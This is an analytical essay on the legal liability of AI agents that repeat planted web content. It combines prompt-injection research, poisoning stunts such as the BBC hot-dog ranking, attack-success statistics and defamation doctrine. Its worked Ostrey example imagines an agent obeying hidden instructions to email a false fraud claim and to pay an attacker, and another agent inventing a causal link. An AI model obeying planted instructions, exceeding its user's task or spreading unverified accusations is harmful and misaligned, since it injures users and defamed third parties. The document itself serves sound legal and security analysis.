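# When an AI agent relays planted third-party content: transmission or authorship

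## How does planted content get into an AI agent, and what does the agent do with it?

An AI agent is a language model that reads outside sources and takes actions for a user, such as browsing, sending messages, posting or buying. Agents read pages that anyone can write, so a stranger can add text meant to change what an agent says or does. Such text is planted content, and whoever plants it is the attacker, even if the motive is only advertising.

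Suppose the planted text is false and damages somebody. The attacker who wrote it may be anonymous or out of reach, so the injured person will seek a remedy from the people behind the agent. These can include the developer that made the model, the deployer that built an agent on it and offers it or puts it to work, and the user who set the task. Whether any of them is liable for the damage depends in good part on how the agent relayed the text. Courts have long treated people who write a damaging statement differently from people who repeat it, sell copies of it or only transmit it, and an agent can resemble any of these, sometimes within one paragraph of output. As of December 2026 no court seems to have decided a case about planted content, so the answer has to come by analogy from older cases about human intermediaries and from the rulings of 2025 and 2026 on AI output.

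### One stream of text

A language model works by continuing text. All the text it has for a given task is in a single sequence, called the context, and the model computes each next piece of output from that whole sequence.

Ordinary software around the model assembles the context, starting with the deployer's standing instructions and then the user's request. The model may then call a tool, such as a web search or a page fetch. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. Any notes the agent makes also go into the context. After a few rounds, the context may contain two sentences from the user and many thousands of words from third parties.

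Software can label these pieces, and developers train models to respect the labels, but the model still receives both commands and data as text. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) trace the weakness of agents to the fact that trusted instructions and third-party material share one natural-language context, and nothing reliably preserves the boundary between them. The security firm Trail of Bits, in its analysis of browsers with built-in agents, *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), treats the failure to tell data from instructions as a fundamental limitation of language models.

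An agent can also take in parts of a web page that a person would not see. Web pages contain code, comments and descriptive fields that a browser does not display, and some or all of this may enter the agent's context, depending on how it fetches pages. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists web pages, embedded documents, advertisements and scripts among the possible carriers of malicious instructions. It adds that browser agents are attractive targets because they can take many actions, such as filling in forms, clicking buttons and downloading files.

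### Claims and instructions

Planted content comes in two kinds, and the law may well treat them differently. A planted claim states something false for the agent to repeat. A planted instruction tells the agent to do something its user did not ask for. When an agent follows an instruction that it found in third-party content, as if that content had authority over it, security researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection. ("Direct" injection is the case where the person typing to the model is the attacker.)

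Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, gives the example of an email containing hidden instructions to forward the last month's internal messages to some address. If a user asks an agent to summarise the inbox and the attack works, the agent forwards the messages as though the user had wanted that. The attacker doesn't need to pick a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

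A planted instruction succeeds only if the agent treats a stranger's words as if they came from its user. A planted claim can succeed without that mistake. A user who asks what has been written online about a company wants the agent to read pages and report their contents, so an agent that repeats a false statement from one of them has done roughly what it was meant to do. It may have been credulous, as a human researcher can be, but nobody has hijacked it. A defence that stops every injected instruction could therefore still let planted claims through. The legal question also changes, from whom the agent's act should be attributed to, in the case of an instruction, to who is responsible for a statement that began with someone else.

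Some planted instructions are meant to get a page's claims repeated. Khodayari and colleagues found a template on 540 pages of a single website that described each page as the authoritative source on its subject and instructed AI systems to trust no other.

A harder case involves no false statement. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (October 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues tested what happens when a seller controls only the text about its product and uses that text to give directions to the customer's agent. The seller asked the agent to keep the product in the foreground, connect it to what the agent knew of the user's needs, and offer follow-up help with it. The seller knew nothing about the user and changed no facts. GPT-5 was the agent, and six language models, including GPT-5, took turns simulating the user. The share of users who chose the seller's product rose in all 18 combinations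 of test environment and simulated user, by an average of 77.4 percentage points in one environment, 47.0 in another and 33.7 in the third. Simulated users may be easier to lead than people, and the product always met the user's core requirements, so the numbers do not carry over to real shoppers. The mechanism is still relevant to authorship, because the agent composed the persuasive reasons from the user's own files.

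### The BBC experiment

The best-known planted claim is harmless. In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, set out to test a tip that anyone could change what AI systems tell people by publishing a blog post. He tells the story in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. On his personal website, which gets little traffic, he published an article ranking the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists, based on a South Dakota championship that does not exist. He ranked himself first, above some invented reporters and some real ones who had agreed to be named.

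*Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an article in which Germain says he wrote the planted article in 20 minutes. Within 24 hours, Google was repeating its ranking to people who asked, in the Gemini app and in AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of its search results. ChatGPT also repeated the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude did not treat it as true. The systems that repeated it sometimes noted that the article might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying it was not satire, and for a while afterwards they seemed to take it more seriously.

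The systems probably searched the web for something their training data, the text from which a model learns, did not cover and found one page on it, as Landymore says in *It's Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People*. Schneier's title suggests that the false article was in the training data itself, but the speed makes that unlikely. The difference could matter legally, because text that a system fetches to answer a question has an address and a time of retrieval, whereas it is very hard to trace a sentence back to one document among the billions in a training set.

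The experiment has limits as evidence. It was one reporter's stunt, with no count of how many queries produced the false answer, on a subject nobody else had written about. A rival attempt shows how much that last condition matters. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article naming herself the winner of a later contest, but the chatbot she was trying to fool kept naming Germain. Germain guesses that his claim had more support by then, which came from his own page, some other blog posts, and a BBC article that repeated the claim to explain that it was untrue. Planted claims probably do best where the web has little competing material, which is more likely for small companies than for celebrities.

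Planted commercial content is already common. Germain told Scientific American about a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind and, in roughly 44 percent of cases, cited a blog post by a company that had ranked itself first. Landymore describes another demonstration from the BBC's reporting, in which Google's AI results on hair transplant clinics in Turkey drew directly on press releases from paid distribution services.

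Search engines have always had this problem, but they show readers the page, and a reader who sees that Germain's website praises Germain can tell that the praise is self-serving. A generated answer may omit the link, and people click less often even when it includes one. Landymore cites a figure of 58 percent fewer clicks when an AI Overview appears above the search results. The hot-dog ranking harmed nobody, since the real journalists in it had consented. Landymore worries about what happens when the planted sentence accuses someone who has not consented.

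### Instructions on the live web

Until recently, most of what researchers knew about planted instructions came from laboratory demonstrations. An April 2026 study by Khodayari and colleagues looked for them on the public web. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They looked for 3,963 typical phrases, most of them variations on telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions. Because such phrases also appear in tutorials and news stories about prompt injection, the team checked the 27,860 matches through a mix of grouping and manual inspection, which left 12,075 real instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. Adding data from two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722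 pages and 2,042 hosts.

The study found planted instructions on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about eight in a million, which is a small proportion for something it calls widespread. The figure is a lower bound because the search would have missed instructions in unusual wording or in languages other than English, pages behind a login, and sites that show AI agents a different version from the one everyone else sees. The average rate also matters less to an attacker, who needs only the one page that a particular agent will read.

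The people who plant instructions have quite different aims, which Khodayari and colleagues sorted as follows. Some instructions serve more than one aim, so the figures add up to more than the total.

| Aim of the instruction | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or spoil the AI system's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
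| Override the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote something or manage a reputation | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

Much of the planted content comes from site owners defending themselves. In the Common Crawl sample, website operators had placed 80.6 percent of the instructions. Another 17.6 percent were in material that others had posted on a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.8 percent were in comments and the like. The instructions usually target scrapers, programs that collect a site's content in bulk. An owner might ask any AI that fills in a form to include a giveaway word, or tell it to return random numbers instead of a summary. "Attacker" is a poor description of such an owner, and a court might agree.

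The table has no row for accusations against a third party. The study's entries under reputation are product promotion, forced citations, favourable reviews, links and the advancement of job candidates, all of which benefit their subject. The method also could not have counted planted claims, because a false statement looks like any other sentence on the web and has no telltale phrase to search for. No one knows how many such statements have been written for AI agents.

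Khodayari and colleagues classed 87 percent of the planted instructions they found as hidden from human readers. About 70 percent of all the instructions sat in places that a browser never displays, such as the technical headers a server sends with a page. Many of the rest were concealed with tiny type, text that matched the background or overlapping elements. A user who opened the page to check it would usually have seen nothing odd. The instructions also tend to last. Among affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, about two thirds already contained a planted instruction at that time.

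### How often the attacks succeed

To test whether models follow planted instructions, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of those they had found and asked 13 models to summarise the page containing each one, in four formats. Models followed the instruction in 3.9 percent of runs when they received the page as plain text and in 1.1 percent when they received it with its markup. Plain text omits the signs that a sentence was hidden, so the instruction looks like ordinary content. The rate was only 0.2 percent for raw server responses, but these were often too long for the models to produce a usable answer. Small models given plain text followed the instruction most often, in 8 percent of runs, while commercial models with undisclosed designs averaged 0.6 percent across all formats. In six runs, a model pointed out the malicious instruction but still followed it.

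These were mostly crude instructions, written once and never revised. Determined attackers refine theirs, and developers now test for that. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic reports a browser test with 110 scenarios and ten attempts at each. Without protective software, Claude Fable 5.1 followed the planted instruction in 2.64 percent of attempts, and at least once in 10 of the scenarios. With the company's strongest protections on, it never followed one. Other Claude models followed the instruction in 0.28 to 6.04 percent of attempts without protection, and one of them followed it once with protection.

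The Decoder reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, also resisted browser attacks in all 129 scenarios of an Anthropic test. But the attacks in the September browser test came from trials against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give false comfort. The same card includes a harsher exercise in which an automated attacker trained on the same 40 coding scenarios it would later face, with 200 attempts at each. A real attacker is unlikely to have such advantages, and the exercise tested an agent writing code rather than reading the web, but the attacker succeeded in 56.87 percent of attempts without the protective probes and 12.80 percent with them. Even with the probes, it beat 36 of the 40 scenarios at least once.

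Attack success rates vary widely between companies' models. Gray Swan, a security firm, runs a benchmark of 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and controlling a computer through its screen. Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0 percent of the time against its Fable 5.1, 9.2 percent against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24 and 53 percent against most of the other models. Anthropic made this comparison itself, and the models may not have had equivalent safeguards.

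Other figures are hard to compare with these. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four American developers in June 2026 and found that Anthropic tested for injection in four settings and OpenAI in one, while Google had published no injection test for the Gemini 3 models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 showed few failures when the attack came through the chat and more when it came through tools and outside content, the route planted content takes. OpenAI describes the model's successor, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had also conceded in a December statement that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

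Attack success rates are clearly falling, at least for the best-protected products. But even a low rate leaves a risk when attempts cost almost nothing. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, an email sent to a thousand inboxes would still work on about one agent. These tests also measure only whether agents obey planted instructions, so an agent could pass all of them and still repeat planted claims.

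### One supplier, six outcomes

A single invented example makes the legal questions easier to follow. A purchasing manager at a manufacturer asks an agent for a short report on a possible supplier, Ostrey Castings, which makes metal parts. The agent has access to the manager's email and to an account for paying invoices. It reads Ostrey's website, some trade news and a page on what looks like an industry newsletter.

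The attacker controls the newsletter page. Its visible text falsely states that Ostrey faces prosecution for fraud; no prosecutor has charged the company with anything. The page's code also contains an instruction to AI agents that is invisible in a browser. In variants 1 to 4, the agent ignores the instruction and only the false claim does harm.

1. Exact quotation with the source named: the report reproduces the newsletter's sentence in quotation marks and identifies the newsletter.
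2. Paraphrase with the source named: the report states that, according to the newsletter, Ostrey is facing fraud charges.
3. Bare assertion: the report states that Ostrey is facing fraud charges, and gives no source.
4. Synthesis: the trade news mentions, correctly, that Ostrey's finance director left in the spring. The agent combines the two items and writes that the director left because of the prosecution, a connection that no source made.
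5. Sending: the hidden instruction tells agents to warn other buyers, and the agent emails the fraud claim to the manager's contacts from the manager's account.
6. Paying: the hidden instruction demands a payment, and the agent transfers the manufacturer's money to the attacker.

Variant 2 becomes variant 3 if a few words are dropped, which an agent could easily do when it shortens a draft. Variant 3 is also the closest to Germain's description of the answers about his hot dogs. In variant 4, the attacker supplied the claim of a prosecution, but the model produced the explanation for the director's departure. The recipients in variant 5 have good reason to think the manager is writing to them. Variant 6 costs the manufacturer money but doesn't harm Ostrey's reputation, so defamation law is of little use there.

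The variants are also not equally likely. An agent that routinely reads the web will produce something like 1, 2 or 3 whenever it accepts a bad page as true. Variants 5 and 6 require an injection to succeed. The best-protected agents now resist most injections, but many others do not.

For the variants that spread the fraud claim, defamation law recognizes three roles for people who handle other people's words. A republisher repeats another person's statement and is liable as if they had made it. A distributor, such as a bookseller, passes on someone else's publication and is liable only if they knew or had reason to know what it contained. A conduit, such as a telephone company, supplies only the means of transmission and is usually not liable for the content.

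## What does defamation law say about repeating someone else's statement?

Defamation is the wrong of harming someone's reputation by telling other people something false about them. American defamation law comes mostly from judges' decisions, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practicing lawyers and academics, condenses into books called Restatements. Courts often adopt a Restatement's wording, although it is not a statute. For defamation, they have mostly relied on the 1977 Restatement (Second) of Torts.

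Its § 558, reproduced in a handout from Yale Law Tech (2021), sets four requirements. There must be a false and defamatory statement about the claimant, an unprivileged publication of it to a third party, fault amounting at least to negligence, and either proof of special harm (in practice, a financial loss) or a statement of a kind that needs no such proof. A statement is defamatory if it tends to lower someone in the community's estimation or to deter others from dealing with them. A false report that Ostrey Castings faces prosecution for fraud would tend to do both.

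In defamation law, "publication" covers any communication of the statement to a third person, as a comment in *Restatement Second 652D* points out, so a report with a single reader counts. English law has a higher threshold. Under the Defamation Act 2013, the claimant must show serious harm to reputation, which for a business means serious financial loss. Nataly Tedone, writing on the media law blog Inforrm in July 2026, thinks a claimant would struggle to show this if the only person who saw an AI system's false statement did not believe it. Ostrey would have a stronger case if the purchasing manager believed the report and took a large order elsewhere.

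The degree of fault a claimant must prove depends on who is suing. In the United States, as The ALI Adviser's *Project Spotlight* explains, public officials and public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Private claimants usually need to prove only negligence. Ostrey, an ordinary maker of metal parts, would probably count as a private claimant.

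### The republication rule

Under § 578 of the Restatement, a person who repeats a defamatory statement is "subject to liability as if he had originally published it". Naming the original speaker does not change this. In *Cianci v. New Times Publishing Company* (1980), the federal appeals judge Henry Friendly applied the rule to a magazine that had quoted an old rape accusation against the mayor of Providence, who denied it. Friendly wrote that, unless a privilege protected the magazine, it was as liable for the accusations it quoted as if it had made them. He adopted an earlier court's view that this holds even if the republisher expressly says it does not believe the accusation. The court sent the case back for trial without deciding whether the magazine had to pay.

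Friendly's best example is a 1969 case, *Olinger v. American Savings and Loan Association*. A lender wrote to an army colonel's superiors that "Mrs. Olinger reports that" her husband would not keep up the payments on two loans. The lender could say that its letter was true because Mrs. Olinger had reported exactly that. The court rejected the argument, holding that proving a source made a statement does not prove the statement is true.

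That is why "I only reported what the page said" usually fails as a defence. The sentence "the newsletter says Ostrey faces prosecution" makes a true claim about the newsletter and a false one about Ostrey, and courts test the one about Ostrey. Expressing scepticism may not help either. *Is Accurately Repeating a Defamatory Allegation Itself Defamatory?*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes a Rhode Island newspaper that reported a rumour linking a developer to arson. The newspaper told readers that some residents were stretching the facts and that fire officials suspected local children. The state's highest court held in 1985 that the report could still be defamatory.

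The main reason for the rule is that repetition can do far more damage than the original statement. Friendly argued that without the rule, a publisher could take a private remark that had done little harm, print it for thousands of readers, and owe no damages. Agents raise much the same concern, as the spread of Germain's hot-dog ranking showed.

English courts have a similar rule, called the repetition rule. According to Press Gazette, the judges in *Stern v Piper* explained that the rule stops a jury from finding a report of a rumour true merely because the rumour existed, or from giving the report a milder meaning than the original allegation. Adding "alleged" or "claimed" is therefore unlikely to protect a publisher, as Jaffa Law's *One-all at half-time in Mike Ashley v Times Newspapers Ltd* notes.

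In England, having a reliable source may not protect someone who repeats a defamatory claim. In *Shah v Standard Chartered Bank*, the bank had passed on suspicions about two men to the Bank of England. According to the headnote, reproduced in the online collection *Defamation* (2007), the bank had to show objectively reasonable grounds for suspecting them, and it was not enough to show that its information came from an honest and reliable source. The Daily Mail tried a different defence when a former nanny to the Blair family sued over an article that contained both another newspaper's claim about her and her denial. Press Gazette reports that the Mail relied on European human rights case law and argued that it had reported the claim neutrally. According to Swan Turton's *The impact of a published denial*, the Court of Appeal affirmed the repetition rule, but still had to consider whether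 the denial was a "sufficient antidote" to the claim.

In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act often overrides the republication rule for people who repeat others' statements online. Whether it also covers an agent's output is a separate question, and the rest of this analysis assumes that it does not.

### Could an agent use the exceptions?

American law sometimes allows people to repeat false accusations because the public, or a particular listener, has good reason to hear them. Each exception has conditions, most of which concern the source.

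The oldest is the fair report privilege, which protects a fair and accurate account of a public trial or a public meeting of a government body, even if the reporter knows that a witness is lying. Friendly's rationale is that any member of the public could have attended, so the press attends on the public's behalf. An agent that accurately summarises a court's own records has a reasonable argument for the same protection. But an agent that repeats the newsletter has not read an official record, and there is no prosecution of Ostrey to report.

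An attacker might try to get around this by making a false accusation to the police or filing a complaint with another official body, then posting the document online for the agent to quote. Friendly found that older cases deny the privilege to reports of accusations made to the police, and that it generally does not extend to complaints on which no official has acted. Some newer decisions apply the privilege more broadly. The Digital Media Law Project adds that a writer who relies on an official document must attribute the information to it, so an agent that drops its sources could lose a privilege it would otherwise have.

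Neutral reportage is a newer and more contested privilege. It began with Kaufman (1977), in *Edwards v. National Audubon Society*. The Audubon Society, a conservation group, had written that scientists who cited its bird counts in defence of the pesticide DDT were either paid to lie or repeating things they knew little about. A New York Times reporter obtained five names from the society, reached three of the scientists and printed their denials alongside the charge. A jury found against the newspaper. The appeals court reversed, holding that the press may accurately and disinterestedly report serious charges that "a responsible, prominent organization" makes against a public figure, whatever the reporter privately thinks of them. A publisher who endorses the charge or deliberately distorts it loses the protection.

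The newsletter about Ostrey meets almost none of these conditions. Nobody knows who runs the newsletter, Ostrey is not a public figure, and the agent has not asked the company for its side. The accusation in *Edwards* was newsworthy because the Audubon Society had made it, but an obscure web page's accusation of fraud against a parts supplier is hardly newsworthy.

Most courts that have considered the neutral reportage privilege have rejected it, including Pennsylvania's highest court, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, although a few others have extended it to any source who is not anonymous. In New York, the federal courts accept it but the state courts reject it, according to Media Law Resource Center's *The Neutral Reportage Doctrine*. The Digital Media Law Project warns that some states may not apply it to publishers outside the traditional press.

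Keith Buell's *Start Spreading the News* argues for a broader rule that would protect neutral news media when they repeat charges from disreputable people, publications and websites. Buell considers the *Edwards* conditions outdated because such charges now play a significant part in public debate. Under this rule, the newsletter's poor reputation would no longer rule out protection. But the argument depends on the charge already being part of public debate, and a charge planted for machines on a page with hardly any human readers is not part of that debate until an agent repeats it.

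The wire service defence protects newspapers that reprint copy from a news agency. It dates from a 1933 Florida case, *Layne v. Tribune Co.*, and many states have since adopted it. A local paper cannot re-report every dispatch from abroad, so it may rely on a generally recognised and reliable agency. Courts usually also require that the paper did not know the story was false, that nothing in the text should have made it suspicious, and that it did not change the story substantially. An agent that quotes an agency dispatch word for word might qualify, but its case weakens the more it paraphrases. An agent that quotes the newsletter does not qualify, because the newsletter is not a recognised news agency.

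Paid distribution could make this harder to judge. The press releases that shaped Google's answers about Turkish hair transplant clinics also came through distribution services, and an agent might easily mistake them for news. But a press release is the customer's own account of itself, so a court would have little reason to treat it as the work of a reliable newsroom.

The exception that fits best is § 602 of the Restatement, which newspapers rarely need. As The Volokh Conspiracy explains, it allows a person to pass on a damaging rumour in private, even without believing it, if the relationship between the parties, the importance of the interests at stake and the likely harm make it reasonable to do so. The speaker must present it as rumour or suspicion, not as fact. One of the Restatement's illustrations is telling a friend about a rumour that concerns the honesty of the friend's employee.

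A buyer's research assistant who reports a rumour about a supplier is in much the same position as the friend, because the manager has money at stake and asked to be told. So § 602 could protect an agent's report if a court treated the company behind the agent like the friend. A court might not, because the friend tells one person, while a widely used agent may give the same rumour to everyone who asks about Ostrey.

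### Knowing that some pages are false, but not which

Under § 577 of the Restatement, publication also requires that the defendant communicate the statement to a third person intentionally or negligently. Someone who leaves an accusing letter open on a shared desk may have published it, even if they never meant anyone to read it.

A person can also be liable for failing to remove someone else's statement. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), someone had written a sexual slur about a woman, with her telephone number, on a restroom wall in a California tavern. The tavern owner learned of it and left it there. According to a later decision excerpted by the legal research service Alexi, which cites the case as an example of negligent defamation, the appeal court held that a jury should decide whether the owner had negligently republished the slur. The owner knew about that particular piece of writing,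 whereas the operator of an AI agent (its developer, its deployer or both) usually knows only that the web contains planted content, not which page has it.

In variants 1 and 2, delivering the report is intentional. The deployer built or set up the agent so that it would send reports to the manager, much as a newspaper owner means the paper to go out without having read every line. The dispute would then be about the other kind of fault, which is whether the operator took reasonable care that the report was true. (Variant 5 is different because nobody behind the agent meant those emails to go out, so a court would have to ask whether the sending itself was negligent.)

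Not knowing which page is false is a weak defence to a negligence claim. A shopkeeper who knows that customers spill things must take reasonable care over the floors, even without knowing where the next spill will be. Similarly, a court would ask how likely a planted accusation was, how much harm it could do and how hard it would have been to guard against. The likelihood is hard to establish, because nobody knows how many planted claims there are. The harm and the difficulty of taking precautions are easier to judge. Software can detect that a sentence accuses a named company of a crime, and it could look for a second source or search court records before including the sentence in a report.

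The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* compares such claims with lawsuits over defectively designed products, in which the claimant points to a safer design that the maker could have used. In *Large Libel Models*, the fuller version of the same project, Volokh (2023) concedes that this approach has a serious drawback, because lay judges and juries might have to evaluate complicated technical claims about which designs are feasible. This would be especially difficult for agents, because attackers adapt and an adequate design may become a poor one within months.

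If a public figure sued, an operator's general awareness of planted content would almost certainly not amount to actual malice. In *Edwards*, Kaufman held that even the scientists' vehement denials did not show that the reporter had serious doubts about the charge. An operator who has never seen a particular accusation is even less likely to have serious doubts about it, at least until someone points it out.

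The American Law Institute (ALI) is revising the definition of publication. In 2026 its members approved a first draft of the defamation chapter in the Restatement (Third), subject to amendments, and ALI's *Torts*, the project's page, confirms that people may already cite it as the Institute's position. Robert Post, one of the two professors drafting it, told The ALI Adviser that a person must actually know the content of what they transmit to publish a defamatory statement. Read literally, this could help operators a great deal. A company that never reads its agent's reports could say that it published none of them, which would give companies a reason not to check what their agents write.

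Post's examples, though, are libraries, bookstores, news vendors and perhaps social media platforms, which distribute messages that other people wrote. A court could treat a company differently from these distributors if its product selects and words the report. The Institute's position does not bind courts, and the 1977 rules remain the law where courts have adopted them.

### Liability of the person who wrote it first

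A republisher's liability doesn't relieve the first publisher, who is also liable under § 576 of the Restatement for harm from repetition that they intended or should have expected. Under the Restatement, courts should consider "the known tendency of human beings to repeat discreditable statements about their neighbors". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Possible Damages in Lawsuits Against AI Companies for Defamatory Communications* cites decisions from the District of Columbia, California and Iowa that apply the § 576 principle, and describes it as the majority view, although some states seem to reject it.

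It is much easier to hold an attacker who plants a claim for agents to repeat responsible for the repetition than an ordinary gossip, because the attacker intends it. The page itself may even prove that intent. If a defamatory page told AI systems to trust no other source, its author could hardly claim to be surprised that they repeated it. An older rule supports the same result on different grounds. In an 1896 opinion, Chief Justice Alvey quoted a rule that a person who suggests libellous matter for another to write and a third to publish is as answerable as they are.

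English courts have also considered foreseeable repetition. In *McManus v Beckham* (2002, available on BAILII), the claimants alleged that Victoria Beckham told people in an autograph shop that its signatures were fakes, and that her words foreseeably led to extensive press coverage. The Court of Appeal let them pursue the claim for damage caused by the coverage.

An attacker's words may also lead a model to make statements that the attacker never wrote. *Libel via Language Models*, Wills's study of English and Canadian law, notes that adding "also, X is a terrorist" to a model's context could make it more likely to defame X in answers on unrelated topics. Section 576 deals with repetition, so an attacker would have a better argument against liability for a new accusation than for a repeated one.

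A claimant who can sue both the attacker and the operator may have to separate the damage each did. A small Wisconsin weekly that had copied a libel from the Oshkosh Northwestern argued that the Northwestern's settlement with the claimant also covered the copying. The Wisconsin Supreme Court (1934) agreed that it would if the Northwestern was liable for all the consequences of its article, including copies. But the court described the papers as separate wrongdoers and said the claimant could recover from each the damage it had caused. An operator sued after the attacker had settled would want to argue, as the weekly did, that the settlement covered the repetition too.

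If the manager forwards the agent's report to other buyers, the manager becomes a republisher, and the operator may be liable for that repetition if it was foreseeable. The Dallas Bar Association (2026) expects that future claimants might sue people who repeat AI output, and considers such cases a more natural fit for traditional defamation law than suits against AI companies. It adds that nobody yet knows what negligence or actual malice means for someone who repeats a model's mistake. Pope and Levine-Patton (2026), in *When ChatGPT Lies*, leave open whether a journalist who published ChatGPT's false account of a lawsuit without checking it would have been liable as a republisher.

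### Variants 1 and 2

In variant 1, the agent quotes the newsletter's sentence exactly and names the newsletter. Suppose an outside company supplies the agent to the manufacturer. If the manufacturer ran the agent itself, some American courts would find no publication, since the report never left the company. The accusation is false and defamatory, the manager is a third party, and § 578 still applies when the report quotes its source. Fair report, neutral reportage and the wire service defence are all unavailable, for the reasons above. The supplier's remaining arguments are that it was not negligent, or that § 602 protects a private warning.

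Ostrey would argue that the agent took an accusation of crime from one unknown page and did not try to confirm it. The supplier would answer that the quotation was accurate and that the manager could see where it came from. But the exact quotation creates a problem for the supplier under § 602, because it repeats the newsletter's confident statement of the prosecution as a fact. A court might not accept that the report presented the accusation as only a rumour.

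Variant 2 reads "according to the newsletter, Ostrey is facing fraud charges". It has the same form as "Mrs. Olinger reports that", and the same rule applies. Paraphrasing adds a risk, because an agent can make an accusation worse by rewording it. If the newsletter had written only that investigators were looking at Ostrey, a report of "fraud charges" would not repeat it accurately, and a privilege that protected the original wording might not protect the new wording. The paraphrase in variant 2 stays close to its source, so the supplier's legal position is roughly the same as with the quotation.

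Attribution can still reduce the damage. A manager who learns that the claim comes from an obscure newsletter may look it up or doubt it, and doubt makes them less likely to drop the supplier. Attribution can also affect what a court takes the words to mean. The barristers' chambers 5RB (2016) summarises an English High Court decision on newspaper articles containing hearsay, in which the parties disputed whether the articles meant that the claimant was guilty of fraud or something less. The judge declined to apply the repetition rule mechanically and read each article as a whole, including anything that softened the accusation. On that approach, an attributed report might mean only that there are grounds to suspect Ostrey, which is still defamatory but less serious than saying the company is guilty.

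Attribution is less useful when readers don't check the source, and many will not follow the link. The name of a trade newsletter may also make a claim sound better supported than it is. The supplier would have a stronger position if the report said that a newsletter of unknown ownership makes the accusation, that the agent found no court record or other report to support it, and that the manager should treat it as unconfirmed. That wording fits § 602, gives the supplier evidence of care, and makes the manager less likely to cancel the order.

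## When does an AI's rewriting of its sources become its operator's own statement?

Who first made a false accusation matters little under the American republication rule, but it matters more under German law. In Germany, a company is directly liable for false statements of its own that it publishes, whereas a search engine that only helps people find someone else's statement usually has to act only once it learns of a clear violation. In 2026, two German courts applied this distinction to Google's AI Overviews four days apart and reached opposite results. Neither case involved planted content, but both concerned an AI system that reads and rewrites web pages, as the agent does in the Ostrey example.

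### A publisher mistaken for a scam

In January 2026, a search for Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's online shop, and the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes". Google's autocomplete had suggested the second word. The overview described the shop as known for dubious business practices, listed subscription traps and frequent name changes among the features of the alleged scam, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. Six days later, another overview added unexpected bills for "Premium Gold packages" after phone calls that many people supposedly could not remember. The official text of the later judgment, LG München I (2026), reproduces both overviews.

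The system had apparently confused the publisher with other companies. The first source the overviews cited, a law firm's warning about someone else, did not mention the publisher.

The publisher's lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they used. On 10 February a search still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Meanwhile, some searches had begun to produce a better overview, which warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company of a similar kind.

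On 28 May the Munich Regional Court I (2026) issued a preliminary injunction forbidding Google to repeat most of the claims about the publisher and one of its subsidiaries, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The publisher did not have to prove that Google was at fault, because German law allows an injunction against anyone who unlawfully interferes with another's rights. The court did not rule on damages, which are a separate matter.

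### Why the court called it Google's own statement

German law distinguishes a direct interferer, who causes the harm through its own conduct, from an indirect interferer, who knowingly contributes to it. Courts had long treated conventional search engines as indirect interferers, as Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, a post on an Oxford law blog. A search engine becomes a direct interferer if it adopts the content it shows, which means that a reasonable average user, considering all the circumstances, would think it has visibly taken responsibility for that content. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, has told lower courts to be cautious about finding adoption.

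The Munich court found that the overviews were Google's own statements. They reworded and restructured the search results, from the opening "Yes" to the closing advice. Google had introduced the system and only Google could influence its algorithms, so the court held it responsible for the output. Above all, the overviews contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. No source connected the publisher with the companies it had been mistaken for.

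The court hardly needed the adoption test for the invented connection. A company can only adopt a statement that somebody else has made, and nobody else had claimed this connection existed.

Google argued that its links showed readers that the overviews summarized other people's pages, and that users know not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that the overviews went beyond those pages, and that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if the audience could disprove it with some research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, because some people read only the front page. An overview can likewise be understood by itself as a complete statement, and these overviews gave no hint that they might be wrong, so readers had no particular reason to check them. The court also noted that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to verify all its links.

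The heading telling readers that AI had produced the text did not help Google either. PPC Land, an online marketing trade site, concludes that such a label does not shift responsibility for checking the text from the publisher to the reader.

### The older rulings on search and autocomplete

Google relied on two decisions of the Federal Court of Justice. In the 2018 decision, which concerned ordinary search results, the court held that a search engine need not check pages before listing them. The court reasoned that a general duty to check would endanger search engines, and that people could not make sensible use of the internet without them. The operator also usually has no contact with whoever wrote a page, so it cannot investigate the content. It must act only when a specific notice alerts it to a violation that is obvious at first glance.

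The 2013 decision concerned autocomplete, which suggests search terms as people type. The court held that the suggestions were the operator's own content because its program processed users' searches and formed the associations between words. Even so, the operator generally had to act only once it knew of a possible violation, so classifying output as "own content" does not by itself settle whether the operator is liable.

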